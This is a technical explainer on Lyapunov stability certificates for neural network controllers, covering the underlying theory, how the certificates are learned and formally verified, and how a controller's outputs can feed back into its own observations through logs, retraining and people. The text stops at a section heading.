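# Stability guarantees for learned controllers whose outputs feed back into their own observations

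## What does a Lyapunov certificate prove, and about which system?

Engineers use Lyapunov stability theory, which dates from Aleksandr Lyapunov's 1892 doctoral thesis, to prove that a system with feedback will settle at its target. The proof requires a quantity that is zero at the target and, everywhere else, is positive and decreasing over time, much like the energy of a swinging pendulum with friction. Engineers who find such a quantity can show that the system will settle without solving its equations of motion. The method drew little attention until the Cold War, when engineers found that it worked for aerospace guidance systems that were too nonlinear for their other tools. More recently, researchers have applied it to neural network controllers, often using a second neural network to represent the decreasing quantity. *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (Dawson, Gao and Fan, 2022)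 surveys that work.

A Lyapunov certificate proves stability only for the equations used to model a system, and a learned system can easily start to behave in ways those equations don't describe. For example, a recommender learns from clicks on its own recommendations, and a language-model agent reads notes that it wrote earlier. The original model may not include this feedback. How much the proof still guarantees in that case depends on the details of the theorem, most of which can be seen in an example with one variable.

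### Plant, controller and closed loop

The plant is the system under control, such as an aircraft or a chemical reactor, and the controller chooses its inputs. Time runs in steps, t = 0, 1, 2, ..., and the state x(t) consists of all the variables that, together with the update rule, determine what happens next. For a pendulum, the state is the angle and the angular velocity, because the angle alone doesn't determine which way the pendulum is swinging.

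Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, write the plant as x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)), where u is the controller's output, and the observation as y(t) = h(x(t)), which may be only part of the state. In the simplest case the controller is a rule π that turns the current observation into an input, u(t) = π(y(t)). Substituting the rule into the plant gives the closed loop:

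x(t+1) = F(x(t)), with F(x) = f(x, π(h(x))).

Everything that follows is about F. Connecting the same controller to a different plant, or to the same plant through a different sensor, gives a different F, which needs a new proof. An equilibrium is a state x\* that F leaves unchanged, so F(x\*) = x\*. By convention, we measure the state relative to x\*, which puts the target at x = 0.

A plant with one state variable might follow x' = 1.2x + u, where x' is the value of x at the next step. This could be a crude model of balancing a pole upright, with x as the tilt. Without control, a deviation grows by a fifth at each step, from 8 to 9.6 to 11.52 and so on. If the controller observes x and applies u = −0.7x, the closed loop is x' = 1.2x − 0.7x = 0.5x, and the deviation shrinks from 8 to 4, 2 and 1.

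That loop is stable in all three senses defined in *Lyapunov Theory for Discrete Time Systems* (Bof, Carli and Schenato, 2018), but some systems meet only the weaker definitions. An equilibrium is stable if, for every distance ε, there is a distance δ such that a trajectory starting within δ of it stays within ε for ever. The rule x' = x meets this definition because the state never moves, but for the same reason it never corrects an error. An equilibrium is asymptotically stable if, in addition, trajectories that start close enough converge to it. The rule x' = x − x³ converges to 0 from any start between −1 and 1, but ever more slowly, because its multiplier 1 − x² approaches 1 as x shrinks. Exponential stability adds a rate: |x(t)| ≤ k·γᵗ·|x(0)| for some constants k and γ < 1, where k allows the distance to grow at first. The loop x' = 0.5x has k = 1 and γ = 0.5, so after seven steps its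 distance from 0 is less than one per cent of what it was at the start.

### Lyapunov's conditions and why they suffice

Let B be a closed and bounded region with the target in its interior, and let F be continuous. A Lyapunov function on B is a continuous function V of the state such that

- V(0) = 0,
- V(x) > 0 at every other x in B,
- V(F(x)) < V(x) at every other x in B.

Bof and colleagues use the term "Lyapunov function" even if V does not strictly decrease, as long as it never increases. This weaker condition gives stability, and strict decrease gives asymptotic stability. A Lyapunov certificate is a Lyapunov function together with a proof that the conditions hold on the stated region.

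The argument uses a sublevel set, S = {x in B : V(x) ≤ c}, with c small enough that F maps every point of S into B. If x is in S, then F(x) is in B and V(F(x)) ≤ V(x) ≤ c, so F(x) is also in S. By induction, the trajectory never leaves S. Since V is continuous and positive away from the target, S fits inside any given ball around the target when c is small enough. Trajectories that start in S then stay in that ball, which is what stability means.

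The requirement that the next state lie in B matters in discrete time because a step can jump over a boundary that a continuous path would have to cross. Consider two variables with the rule (x, y) → (0, 2x), the function V = x² + 0.01y², and a square B in which both variables lie between −1 and 1. V falls everywhere in the square except at the target, but the point (0.9, 0) goes to (0, 1.8), which is outside the square, where V has not been checked. Lowering c to 0.25 fixes this, since x then stays within 0.5 and 2x within 1. Yang and colleagues' software explicitly verifies that the next state lies in B. Bof and colleagues do not address this requirement in their proof, which does no harm close to the target, where continuity keeps the next state close as well.

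A trajectory in S also converges to the target. Along it, V decreases and cannot go below zero, so its values approach a limit. Suppose the limit were a positive number m. Then the trajectory would stay in the part of S where V ≥ m. That part is closed and bounded and does not contain the target, so the one-step drop V(x) − V(F(x)), which is continuous and positive there, has a smallest value g > 0. Each step would lower V by at least g, so V would be below zero after more than V(x(0))/g steps, which is impossible. The limit is therefore zero, and V can approach zero only if x approaches the target.

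A stronger condition, that V falls by at least a fixed fraction κ at each step, also gives a convergence rate. Then V(x(t)) ≤ (1 − κ)ᵗ·V(x(0)), and if V lies between two positive multiples of |x|², the state shrinks exponentially. In the running example, V = x² satisfies both conditions. Since V(0.5x) = 0.25x², V falls to a quarter of its value at every step, so κ is 0.75. Starting from x = 8, the first four values of V are 64, 16, 4 and 1.

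### The region of attraction

The loop's region of attraction is the set of starting states from which it converges to the target. If x' = 0.5x holds for every x, that region is the whole line. Bof and colleagues prove the global version of the theorem by also assuming that V grows without limit as x does, so every starting state lies in some bounded sublevel set.

No physical plant follows x' = 0.5x exactly, though. Stein (2003), in a lecture first given in 1989, lists it as a basic fact about unstable plants that closed loops containing them are "only locally stable". The reason is that the controller's output is limited. Suppose that u must stay between −1 and 1. When x is above about 1.43, the controller is at its limit and the loop becomes x' = 1.2x − 1. A state at 5 then stays at 5. From 4.9 the state moves inwards to 4.88, and from 5.1 it moves out to 5.12 and never returns. The region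 of attraction is now the interval between −5 and 5 instead of the whole line. V = x² still falls everywhere inside that interval, but it falls so little near the edge that no single κ covers the whole interval.

A certified region is usually smaller than the true one. Yang and colleagues give the example of a two-dimensional loop that multiplies the state by 0.9 at each step, checked on a square with V equal to the squared distance from the centre. Every trajectory that starts in the square stays there and converges. The standard method takes the largest sublevel set of V that fits inside the square, so it certifies only the inscribed disc and leaves out about a fifth of the area. A starting point outside a certified region may still be safe, but the proof does not cover it.

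A loop can be stable even if no one has found a Lyapunov certificate for it. Bof and colleagues prove that every exponentially stable equilibrium of a smooth map has a Lyapunov function around it, given by the sum of the trajectory's squared distances from the equilibrium over enough future steps. For x' = 0.5x, where x' is the next state, the infinite sum is x²(1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + …) = (4/3)x². For linear loops, x' = Ax, finding a Lyapunov function is routine. Choose a positive definite matrix Q and solve AᵀPA − P = −Q for P. Then V = xᵀPx works exactly when all eigenvalues of A are smaller than 1 in absolute value. For nonlinear loops, the formula is of little practical help because it requires the trajectories that one wanted to avoid computing. With a neural network in the loop, even checking a candidate V is hard because the decrease condition has to hold at infinitely many states.

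### When the loop is random

Noise breaks the third condition because it can increase V on a given step. In *Some Basic Ideas in Stochastic Stability*, Kushner (1974) instead uses a condition on the average: from the current state x, the expected value of V after one step is V(x) − k(x), with k(x) ≥ 0. Probabilists call a sequence of values with this property a supermartingale. Kushner compares it to a gambler's fortune in an unfair game, where the expected fortune after the next round is never more than the current one.

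Suppose the growth factor of the plant in the running example is either 2.0 or 0.4, with equal chance at each step, instead of being fixed at 1.2. Under u = −0.7x, the loop then multiplies x by 1.3 or by −0.3, so x moves away from zero on about half of all steps. But the average of the two squared multipliers is (1.69 + 0.09)/2 = 0.89, so V = x² falls by 11 per cent in expectation at each step, and x converges to zero with probability one.

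When V decreases only in expectation, a trajectory can leave a sublevel set of V. Kushner's bound limits the probability that V ever reaches a level λ to at most V(x)/λ, where x is the starting state. With V = x², a trajectory from x = 1 therefore has at most a one in nine chance of ever reaching a distance of 3 from the origin. The guarantee is weaker if the expected decrease holds only where V < λ. *Lyapunov Criterion for Stochastic Systems and Its Applications in Distributed Computation* (Qin, Cao and Anderson, 2019) states that the trajectory then converges to the states where k is zero with probability at least 1 − V(x(0))/λ. The choice of V also matters more than in a deterministic loop, where any positive power of a Lyapunov function is also a Lyapunov function. Here x⁴ fails because the average of 1.3⁴ and 0.3⁴ is about 1.43, which is greater than 1.

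In this example the noise multiplies x, so it dies away at the target. Kushner remarks that this would not be very common. Suppose instead that the loop is x' = 0.5x + w, where the noise w has mean zero and variance σ² whatever x is. The expected next value of V is 0.25x² + σ², which is below its current value, x², only while x² > (4/3)σ². V therefore falls on average far from the target and rises on average close to it. The trajectory keeps returning to a neighbourhood of zero without settling there, which Kushner calls recurrence. If V falls on average by at least ε per step at every state outside the neighbourhood, the mean time to return from x is at most V(x)/ε.

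Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2021), in *Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales*, base certificates for neural controllers on the same condition. Their target is a small region rather than a point, and they assume that no disturbance can carry the state out of it. Under this assumption, a certificate proves that the state converges to the region with probability one and gives a bound on how long this takes.

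### Contraction

A Lyapunov proof starts from a known equilibrium. If a loop's equilibrium is unknown or might not exist, one can instead check whether the loop's update map is a contraction. A map F is a contraction if it brings any two points closer by at least a fixed factor: |F(x) − F(y)| ≤ q·|x − y| for all x and y, with q < 1. Stefan Banach proved the basic theorem about contractions in 1922. In the version given in the textbook *Dynamic Programming* (2024), a contraction that maps a closed set into itself has exactly one fixed point there, and applying the map repeatedly converges to that point from anywhere in the set.

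If F is a contraction with factor q < 1 and fixed point x\*, then |F(x) − x\*| = |F(x) − F(x\*)| ≤ q·|x − x\*|, so the distance to x\* is a Lyapunov function that shrinks to at most q times its previous value at each step. The loops x' = 0.5x and x' = 0.5x + 3 are both contractions with q = 0.5. The theorem guarantees that the second loop has an equilibrium even if we haven't calculated its value, 6. Davydov and Bullo (2024), in *Perspectives on Contractivity in Control, Optimization, and Learning*, argue that designers should aim for contraction where they can, partly because contracting systems tolerate disturbances well and, under known conditions, remain contracting when connected.

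Contraction is a stronger condition than convergence, at least with ordinary distance. In the loop with limited control, the states 3 and 4 go to 2.6 and 3.8, so the gap between them widens from 1 to 1.2 even though both converge to zero. Davydov and Bullo point out that a system with an exponentially stable equilibrium is still contracting inside the region of attraction under a suitable metric that varies with the state. Finding that metric may be no easier than finding V.

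### What the theorem takes for granted

The proof compares V at successive steps under the same map F, and the smallest drop g exists because there is only one map to minimise over. If the controller keeps learning or the plant wears out, F changes, and it is no longer enough for V to fall at every step. In the running example, if the gain at step t is 0.2 + 1/(t+2)² instead of 0.7, the loop multiplies x by 1 − 1/(t+2)², which is always less than 1. If the gain stopped changing at any step, V = x² would certify the loop from then on. But from x = 8 the state goes to 6, 5.33, 5 and on towards 4, and never falls below 4. Bof and colleagues treat time-varying maps separately, and their theorem excludes this case by requiring V to fall at each step by at least some amount that depends on x but not on t.

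Certifying each version of a changing controller separately does not prove that the changing system is stable either. The rules (x, y) → (2y, 0) and (x, y) → (0, 2x) each send every state to zero in two steps when used alone. But if they alternate, starting with the second, the state (1, 0) goes to (0, 2), then to (4, 0), and keeps quadrupling every two steps. A single Lyapunov function V that decreases under both rules would rule out this growth.

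The theorem also requires the state x to be complete. If anything outside x influences the next step, the same x can lead to different successors, so F(x) has no definite value. Dawson and colleagues assume in their basic theory that the controller observes the full state. For a controller that has only partial observations and must estimate the rest, Yang and colleagues add the estimation error to the state and prove that V decreases for the pair. In the random case, the corresponding requirement is the Markov property, which means that the distribution of the next state depends only on the present state. Qin and colleagues note that most of the classical results rely on this property, and they give a small system that lacks it. At each step the system applies one of three matrices, and the last matrix applied determines which ones may come next. One matrix shrinks only the first coordinate,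 the other two shrink only the second, and the system alternates between the two kinds. The larger coordinate may therefore not shrink in a given step, but over any two steps it shrinks to at most 0.8 of its size. Qin and colleagues handle this by requiring V to decrease over several steps rather than at every step. Another solution is to include the last matrix in the state, and a controller's log or memory can be included in the same way.

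External disturbances must be absent, or at least bounded. With a disturbance d of size at most D at each step, the state of x' = 0.5x + d converges to the band within 2D of zero, rather than to zero itself. If the certificate is only local, a single disturbance can push the state too far for the controller to bring it back. In the loop with limited control, this happens when a disturbance of 1.3 at x = 4 moves the state to 5.1.

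Two further matters fall outside the theorem, so a more careful proof cannot settle them. The first is whether the state converges to a desirable point. If the sensor in the running example reads one unit too high, the controller applies −0.7(x + 1) and the loop becomes x' = 0.5x − 0.7. The state then converges to −1.4 as fast as it previously converged to zero, with an equally valid certificate.

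The other question is whether F describes the real plant. Stein complained that control theorists had come to value abstract theorems over their physical consequences, and he illustrated a result about unstable plants with the Gripen fighter prototype that crashed on landing in 1989 and the Chernobyl reactor. He held the control system partly responsible for both accidents. Hardware departs from its model through unmodelled dynamics and limits on power, among other things, and these departures are most dangerous when the plant is unstable. The controller with gain 0.7 tolerates some error, since it stabilises any plant whose growth factor is below 1.7. If the true factor is 1.8, the loop is x' = 1.1x and the deviation grows by a tenth at every step.

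## How is a certificate for a neural controller learned and checked?

For a linear loop, researchers can find a Lyapunov function by solving a matrix equation. There is no such method for a loop that contains a neural network, so they train the Lyapunov function V much as they train the controller, usually at the same time. They then use a program to try to prove that V decreases at every state in a region. Training produces only a candidate certificate, so if the proof fails, there is no guarantee, however well the controller performs.

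### Training V and the controller together

Designers can satisfy two of the three Lyapunov conditions before training starts, by choosing the form of V. Yang and colleagues use

V(x) = |φ(x) − φ(0)| + ‖(εI + RᵀR)x‖₁,

with the target at x = 0. Here φ is a neural network, R is a matrix that training adjusts, ε is a small positive number, and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. Both terms are zero at the target and neither can be negative. The second is positive everywhere else, because the matrix εI + RᵀR sends no other vector to zero. V therefore has the right shape whatever weights training produces. They build the controller in a similar way, subtracting the network's output at the target so that the target stays an equilibrium.

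The third condition, that V falls, has to come from training. The loss function penalises the amount by which V at the next state exceeds (1 − κ)V(x), where κ is the fraction by which V should fall at each step. In the running example, suppose V = |x|, κ = 0.1 and the controller is u = −kx, with the gain k still to be learned. At k = 0.2 the loop is x' = x, so V does not fall and the penalty is 0.1|x|. Raising the gain lowers the penalty until it reaches zero at k = 0.3. Training then stops raising the gain, although a gain of 0.7 would bring the state back much faster.

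Random states are a poor choice for this penalty because violations may occupy only a small part of the region. Most methods instead alternate between searching for states where the current V fails and retraining on them, which is called counterexample-guided synthesis. Earlier versions searched with an exact solver, which was slow. Yang and colleagues start from many random states and move each one in the direction that increases the violation, pushing it back whenever it leaves the region. This search needs only gradients, so they don't need the slow solver until training is over.

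*Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) points out that training can also lower the penalty by making V so large almost everywhere that the certified region, where V is below a threshold ρ, shrinks to almost nothing. This solution is useless, so the loss needs another term that rewards a large region.

Joint training often fails if the controller and V both start from random weights. In *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026) first train the controller to imitate a standard linear one, then train V for that controller, and then adjust the two together.

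### Passing every test is not a proof

Even if V falls at every training state and the search finds no more counterexamples, the region still contains infinitely many unchecked states. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*. They checked their controllers by simulating trajectories from random starting states, by searching for counterexamples with gradients, and by formal proof. When they left out the counterexample stage of training, their controllers for two systems passed the simulation test in every run but always failed the other two checks.

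Their largest system, a drone with 12 state variables, gave a similar result even with the full training. More than a million simulated trajectories from the claimed region all converged, yet a longer search often still found states where the Lyapunov condition fails. A trajectory can converge even if V rises briefly along the way, but such a V is not a Lyapunov function, so the simulations are the only evidence of convergence. If the million starting states were drawn independently, the failure rate for such draws is, with 95 per cent confidence, at most about three in a million. A small pocket of bad states could still exist, and a disturbance could push the loop into it far more often than random sampling would suggest.

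### Proving a region by hand

A program can check infinitely many states by calculating with ranges of values. In the running example, x' = 1.2x + u with u = −0.7x and V = |x|, the task is to prove that V falls at every x between 0.5 and 1.

The simplest method is interval arithmetic, which replaces each quantity with a range that must contain it. If x is in [0.5, 1], then 1.2x is in [0.6, 1.2] and u is in [−0.7, −0.35]. Adding the two lower ends and the two upper ends puts x' in [−0.1, 0.85]. The true range is [0.25, 0.5]. The calculated range is wider because the method treats 1.2x and u as independent, and x' could equal 0.85 only if x were 1 in the first term and 0.5 in the second. The method proves a decrease only if the largest possible V(x') is below the smallest V(x). Here 0.85 is not below 0.5, so the check neither proves nor disproves a decrease.

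The remedy is to cut the range into pieces and try again on each one. Computer scientists call this branch-and-bound.

| Range of x | Calculated range of x' | Largest V(x') | Smallest V(x) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0.5, 1] | [−0.1, 0.85] | 0.85 | 0.5 | cut in half |
| [0.75, 1] | [0.2, 0.675] | 0.675 | 0.75 | passes |
| [0.5, 0.75] | [0.075, 0.55] | 0.55 | 0.5 | cut in half |
| [0.5, 0.625] | [0.1625, 0.4] | 0.4 | 0.5 | passes |
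| [0.625, 0.75] | [0.225, 0.4625] | 0.4625 | 0.625 | passes |

The three pieces that pass cover [0.5, 1], so V falls at every state in that interval, including those no one tried.

This method cannot extend the check all the way to the target. On a piece [a, b] with a above zero, the upper end for x' is 1.2b − 0.7a. The test requires this to be below a, so b must be less than about 1.42 times a. The pieces must therefore shrink in proportion to their distance from zero. Covering the range from 1 down to 0.01 takes at least 14 pieces, and no finite number reaches 0. On a piece [0, b], the calculated range is [−0.7b, 1.2b], so the largest V(x') is 1.2b while the smallest V(x) is 0. The test fails for any b above zero, and halving the piece still leaves one that touches zero.

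Linear bounds do better because they keep x in the calculation as a variable. The controller in the example is equivalent to a two-neuron network, u = −0.7·ReLU(x) + 0.7·ReLU(−x), where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. When x is not negative, the first neuron outputs x and the second outputs 0, so x' = 1.2x − 0.7x = 0.5x exactly. V(x') − V(x) is then −0.5x, which is negative everywhere on [0, b] except at the target, so one calculation covers [0, 1].

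If a neuron's input can have either sign, no single line describes its output, so the program bounds the output between two lines. For inputs between −1 and 1, the upper line rises from 0 to 1, so at x = 0 it gives 0.5 although the neuron gives 0. This gap makes the check fail at the target, where V leaves no margin for error. Splitting the input range at zero removes the gap in this example, and Yang and colleagues changed their verifier to prioritize splits at the target for the same reason.

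### The last small neighbourhood

Cutting at the target is not always enough when there are several variables and the plant is nonlinear, so many methods leave a small neighbourhood of the target out of the verification. Li and colleagues describe Yang and colleagues' verification as excluding a small box around the target. Ledesma Martin and Pauli also exclude a small neighbourhood, and say that their result does not establish asymptotic stability. Under some further conditions, the result does show that the state gets close to the target and stays close.

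Li and colleagues choose the excluded set more carefully. They exclude the states where V is at most c₁ and prove that V falls wherever it lies between c₁ and a larger number c₂. They also prove that no trajectory escapes through the edge of the region. Every trajectory that starts with V at most c₂ therefore enters the excluded set in finite time and never leaves it.

Hu, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, use a second argument to cover the excluded ball around the target. The loop is nearly linear there, so they find a quadratic Lyapunov function for the linear part and calculate how far from the target it remains valid despite the curvature. If that distance is large enough compared with the excluded radius, the two arguments leave no gap. For a magnetically levitated iron ball, they exclude a radius of 0.04 in rescaled units, and the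 second argument allows up to 0.0617. However, they estimate the curvature by sampling, so this step is an empirical test in an otherwise formal proof. If the true curvature were more than about 1.5 times the largest sampled value, there would be a gap between the two arguments.

### Four kinds of solver

Bound propagation, which carries bounds through a network layer by layer, is a recent choice for this job. Three older methods are still used.

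SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers look for a state that breaks the Lyapunov conditions. If the solver proves that no such state exists, the conditions hold. Most of this literature uses dReal, which can handle sines and other smooth functions and also works by cutting up intervals. It stops cutting at a chosen precision, so a violation it reports may be a state that only comes close to breaking the conditions, but if it finds no violation, that is a proof. dReal is slow. Li and colleagues compared it with bound propagation on six certificates for two-variable systems. dReal took almost 11 hours on one certificate and 114 seconds on the easiest, while bound propagation took 4 seconds on each of these two. On a cart balancing a pole, which has four variables, dReal gave no answer and bound propagation took 21 hours.

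Mixed-integer programming describes each ReLU neuron exactly, with a variable that is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. The solver maximises V(x') − V(x) over a piece of the region, and a negative maximum proves that V decreases there. But if n neurons could be either on or off within that piece, there are up to 2ⁿ combinations to consider. The plant must also be piecewise linear, or the user must enclose it between linear functions. Yang and colleagues found this method slightly faster than their own on a pendulum (8 seconds against 11) but slower on the cart and pole (448 seconds against 129).

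Sums-of-squares methods try to write the drop in V as a sum of squared polynomials, which cannot be negative. In the running example with V = x², the drop is x² − 0.25x² = 0.75x², which is already a square. For polynomial systems, an efficient optimisation can find such a sum, but neither a ReLU network nor a sensor that stops measuring beyond five metres is polynomial.

Bound propagation is faster mainly because it follows the structure of the network and can process many pieces in parallel on a graphics processor. Each extra state variable still adds work, because halving a box along every side gives 4 pieces in two dimensions, 256 in eight and 4,096 in twelve.

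### Checking only where the certificate applies

The standard method certifies the largest sublevel set of V inside a box, but first requires a proof that V falls throughout the box. This is stricter than necessary, because V doesn't need to fall at states outside that set. In the loop with limited control, for example, a state at 5 stays there, so no V can fall at that point. Every attempt on the box [−6, 6] must therefore fail, although most of the box lies in the region of attraction.

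Yang and colleagues replaced the old condition with a test that a state x in the box passes if either V(x) is at least ρ, or V falls by the fraction κ and the next state is still in the box. A verifier can check this over the whole box, but the decrease is required only where V is below ρ. In the example, V = |x| passes with ρ = 4.9 and κ = 0.004. To find the largest ρ that works, they repeat the verification with different values of ρ.

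This change let them train and certify a controller for a planar quadrotor, a model of a drone that moves in a vertical plane and has six state variables. The proof took 1.1 hours. Under the old condition, their search kept finding counterexamples throughout training.

They also found an error in an earlier certificate that Wu, Clark and colleagues published in 2023 for a model aircraft with six variables. The code was meant to exclude only a tiny cube around the target, where every variable is below 0.1 in size, but it excluded every state in which any variable was below 0.1 in size. In a six-dimensional cube with variables between −1 and 1, that is about 47 per cent of the volume instead of a millionth. After its developers fixed the code, training no longer succeeded on that system. A computer proof covers the region that the program checked, which may differ from the region described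 in the paper.

### Controllers that see only part of the state

A controller often cannot measure everything it needs. Yang and colleagues train a third network, an observer, to help estimate the missing variables. The observer keeps a running estimate x̂ of the state. At each step it applies the plant model to x̂ and corrects the result using the difference between the sensor reading y and the reading x̂ would produce. If the estimate is exact, the correction is zero and the estimate stays exact.

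When the controller uses an estimate x̂, V must fall for the plant's state x and the estimation error e = x̂ − x taken together. In the running example, suppose the controller applies u = −0.7x̂ and the observer reduces its error to e' = 0.3e. The plant then follows x' = 0.5x − 0.7e. V = |x| fails because an error of 1 moves the state from 0 to −0.7, which raises V. V = |x| + 2|e| works because its next value is at most 0.5|x| + 0.7|e| + 0.6|e|, which is at most 65 per cent of its current value. The state may move away from the target for a while, as long as the error shrinks enough to make up for it.

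With this method, Yang and colleagues produced what they describe as the first formal neural certificates for control from partial measurements. One is for a pendulum whose controller sees only the angle and can apply at most a third of the torque that gravity exerts when the pendulum is horizontal. Earlier neural certificates for a pendulum assumed full measurements and allowed 24 times as much torque. The other is for a planar quadrotor that must hold its height using lidar, a sensor that measures distances with light. The quadrotor system has four state variables and four estimation errors, and the proof took 8.9 hours. Both proofs assume that the observer's copy of the plant model is exact and that the sensor has no noise, so the only uncertainty is in the initial state and the initial estimate.

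### Training a controller that is easy to verify

A controller can satisfy the Lyapunov condition everywhere and still take hours to verify, because the calculated bounds on its network are loose. Training on counterexamples does little to tighten these bounds, since each counterexample is a single state. Shi and colleagues instead divide the region into small boxes and train the networks to lower the calculated upper bound on the violation in each box. The bound is a differentiable function of the weights, so ordinary gradient training works. After each pass through the data, they halve the boxes that still fail.

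For the lidar quadrotor, training began with about 44,000 boxes and ended with 20 million, of which 94 per cent passed without further splitting. The verifier started from those boxes and split the remaining ones until every piece passed. Verification took 0.8 hours instead of 8.9, and the certified region is 164 times larger than the one Yang and colleagues obtained.

The verification time of 0.8 hours depends on giving the verifier the boxes from training. Without them, the verifier had not finished after 12 hours. Training took 2 hours instead of 7.5 minutes, so the total time fell from 9 hours to 2.8. Because the region has eight dimensions, 164 times the volume makes it only about 1.9 times as wide in each direction, and it fills only about a thousandth of the box that the researchers considered. The improvement is still useful, especially for a controller that changes often, since every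 update needs a new proof.

### Other ways to find V

Li and colleagues look for larger regions in continuous time, where V must fall along the direction in which the state is moving. They use a theorem by Vladimir Zubov about a function W that is 0 at the target and rises to 1 exactly at the edge of the true region of attraction. One such W adds up the distance from the target along the whole future trajectory and maps the total to the range from 0 to 1. If the trajectory never converges, the total is infinite and W is 1. For the loop with limited control, a discrete version of W would reach 1 at −5 and 5.

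This lets training locate the edge of the region. Li and colleagues draw some training states from inside the current estimate of the region and others from where W is close to 1, and they enlarge the training box when simulated trajectories leave it and come back. A second stage then removes counterexamples. For the cart and pole, they verified a region more than 330 times larger than the best earlier one. For the six-variable quadrotor, they report a region 150,000 times larger, but they could not prove the Lyapunov condition over it and relied on the gradient search instead.

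Ledesma Martin and Pauli restrict the form of V more tightly. They set V(x) = ½|G(x) − G(0)|², where G is a network that neither stretches nor shrinks distances beyond fixed limits. V then lies between two known multiples of |x|², but its sublevel sets can take more varied shapes than the ellipses of a quadratic function. After training, they enlarge the certified region by verifying successive rings around the original box until one fails. On a pendulum, the final region was on average 2.5 times as large as with a quadratic V. On a vehicle following a path, however, the region was 2.3 times as large with the quadratic V.

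Pauli and Barreau (2026), in *Joint Learning of Control Lyapunov Functions and Controllers via Stable-by-Design Surrogates*, start instead from a loop that is stable by construction, which they get by altering the real loop's equations just enough wherever V would fall too slowly. No controller produces this altered loop, so they train the controller and V to bring the real loop close to it. If the remaining gap is small enough everywhere outside a neighbourhood of the target, the real loop is stable from every starting state. They checked their learned functions with a numerical search, which they note is not a formal certificate, so the hard step of proving an inequality over a whole region remains.

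The lidar quadrotor, with eight variables, is the largest system in these works for which researchers have verified the full decrease condition over a certified region.

| Work | System | Variables | Result | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | planar quadrotor with lidar | 8 | V falls throughout the certified region | 0.8 hours |
| Li and colleagues | cart and pole | 4 | proof that trajectories enter a small set around the target | 21 hours |
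| Li and colleagues | planar quadrotor | 6 | proof that trajectories never leave a certain set | 58 hours |
| Li and colleagues | quadrotor in three dimensions | 12 | simulated trajectories converge | no proof |

The networks are small as well. Shi and colleagues' quadrotor controllers have eight neurons in each hidden layer.

### Plants known only from data

All the methods so far, except that of Hu and colleagues, start from known equations for the plant. If the equations come from data, the proof must also allow for errors in them. In *Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees*, Zhou, De Sterck and colleagues (2022) train one network to model the plant and then require V to fall by a margin β under that model. The margin must exceed the largest effect the model's error could have on V.

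The model's error at the nearest sample gives a bound on its error at any other state. Between the two points, the plant's output can change by at most its Lipschitz constant (the greatest rate at which its output changes with its input) times the distance, and the same holds for the model. For a vehicle following a path, the two constants are 45 and 108, and no state is more than 0.0001 from a sample, which adds at most 0.0153 to the error. The model is off by up to 0.007 at the samples themselves, so the total is at most 0.0223. V changes by at most 4.43 per unit of distance, so the error can affect its rate of change by at most about 0.099, which is just within a margin of 0.1.

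The method needs samples very close together. For an oscillator with two variables, Zhou and colleagues used 9 million, equivalent to 3,000 in each direction. The same spacing in three dimensions would take 27 billion. They must also know the plant's Lipschitz constant in advance. They cannot work it out from the samples, because the plant could behave differently between them. Near the target, V cannot fall by a fixed margin, so in that region they assume they know the plant's linear approximation and use a linear argument.

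Hu and colleagues need far less data because they make a stronger assumption, that the plant is a combination of known functions, such as x₁ and x₁x₂, with unknown coefficients. If the measurements are exact and varied enough, a few samples determine the coefficients, and 50 were enough for the levitated ball. With noisy measurements, many sets of coefficients fit the data, and V must fall for all of them. In the running example, noisy data might show only that the growth factor is between 1.1 and 1.3. With a gain of 0.7, the loop multiplies x by between 0.4 and 0.6, so V = |x| falls in every case. The guarantee requires a complete list of functions and a known limit to the noise. If a term is missing, the real plant could behave in a way that none of the fitted models does.

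Both groups sampled states and inputs independently of each other. In data recorded while a controller is operating, the input depends on the state, so u would always be −0.7x in the running example.

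## How do a controller's outputs return to its observations, and what does that do to the proof?

In the certificates described so far, a controller's output affects its next observation only by moving the plant, which the controller then observes. Many deployed systems have other return paths, or routes by which earlier outputs reach later inputs. For example, a robot may read a record of its own past commands, and a bank may retrain its lending model on the loans that the model approved. A certificate requires a complete state, so the state must include whatever the outputs change along these paths.

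### Four return paths

| Return path | What the outputs change | Delay | Variable missing from the original state | Assumption that fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant | the physical state | one step | anything the plant model omits, such as a motor's lag | the model describes the real plant |
| Log or memory | a record that the controller reads | one step, or as long as the record lasts | the contents of the record | the controller's output depends only on x |
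| Training data | the controller's parameters | the time between retrainings | the parameters and the stored data | F is the same at every step |
| People and other systems | how they behave | from milliseconds for trading programs to years for people | the state of the population or of the other system | the plant's response does not depend on past outputs |

Lyapunov certificates are designed for the plant path, since x is already in the state. That path is a problem if the model is wrong, or if nobody has checked the learned controller against a model. Each of the other paths adds variables to the state. A week-long trial cannot reveal a loop that closes once a year, because the missing variable looks constant during the trial.

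Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, divide the loops in automated decision-making more finely, by the component that a decision changes. What they call the model loop is the training-data path: a hiring algorithm learns only about the skills of people who were hired. In a sampling loop, decisions change who uses the system. If a speech recogniser works badly for non-native speakers, they stop using it, so later training data include even fewer of them. An individual loop changes people themselves, as when news recommendations shift a reader's opinions, and an outcome loop changes the result being predicted, as when a high interest rate makes a borrower more likely to default. A feature loop changes only what the system measures. For example, how long users look at each item depends partly on what the recommender chose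 to show them, even if their interests never change. This loop is therefore close to the log path.

One system can have all of these loops at once. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) gives the example of lending, where a decision can affect a person's creditworthiness, their credit score, whether they repay, the data for the next model and who applies in future. Memory creates a feedback loop only if the system's outputs change what is stored. If a lender adds the same cases to its training data whatever it decides, Pagan and colleagues count this as an open loop with memory.

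### A controller that reads its own last output

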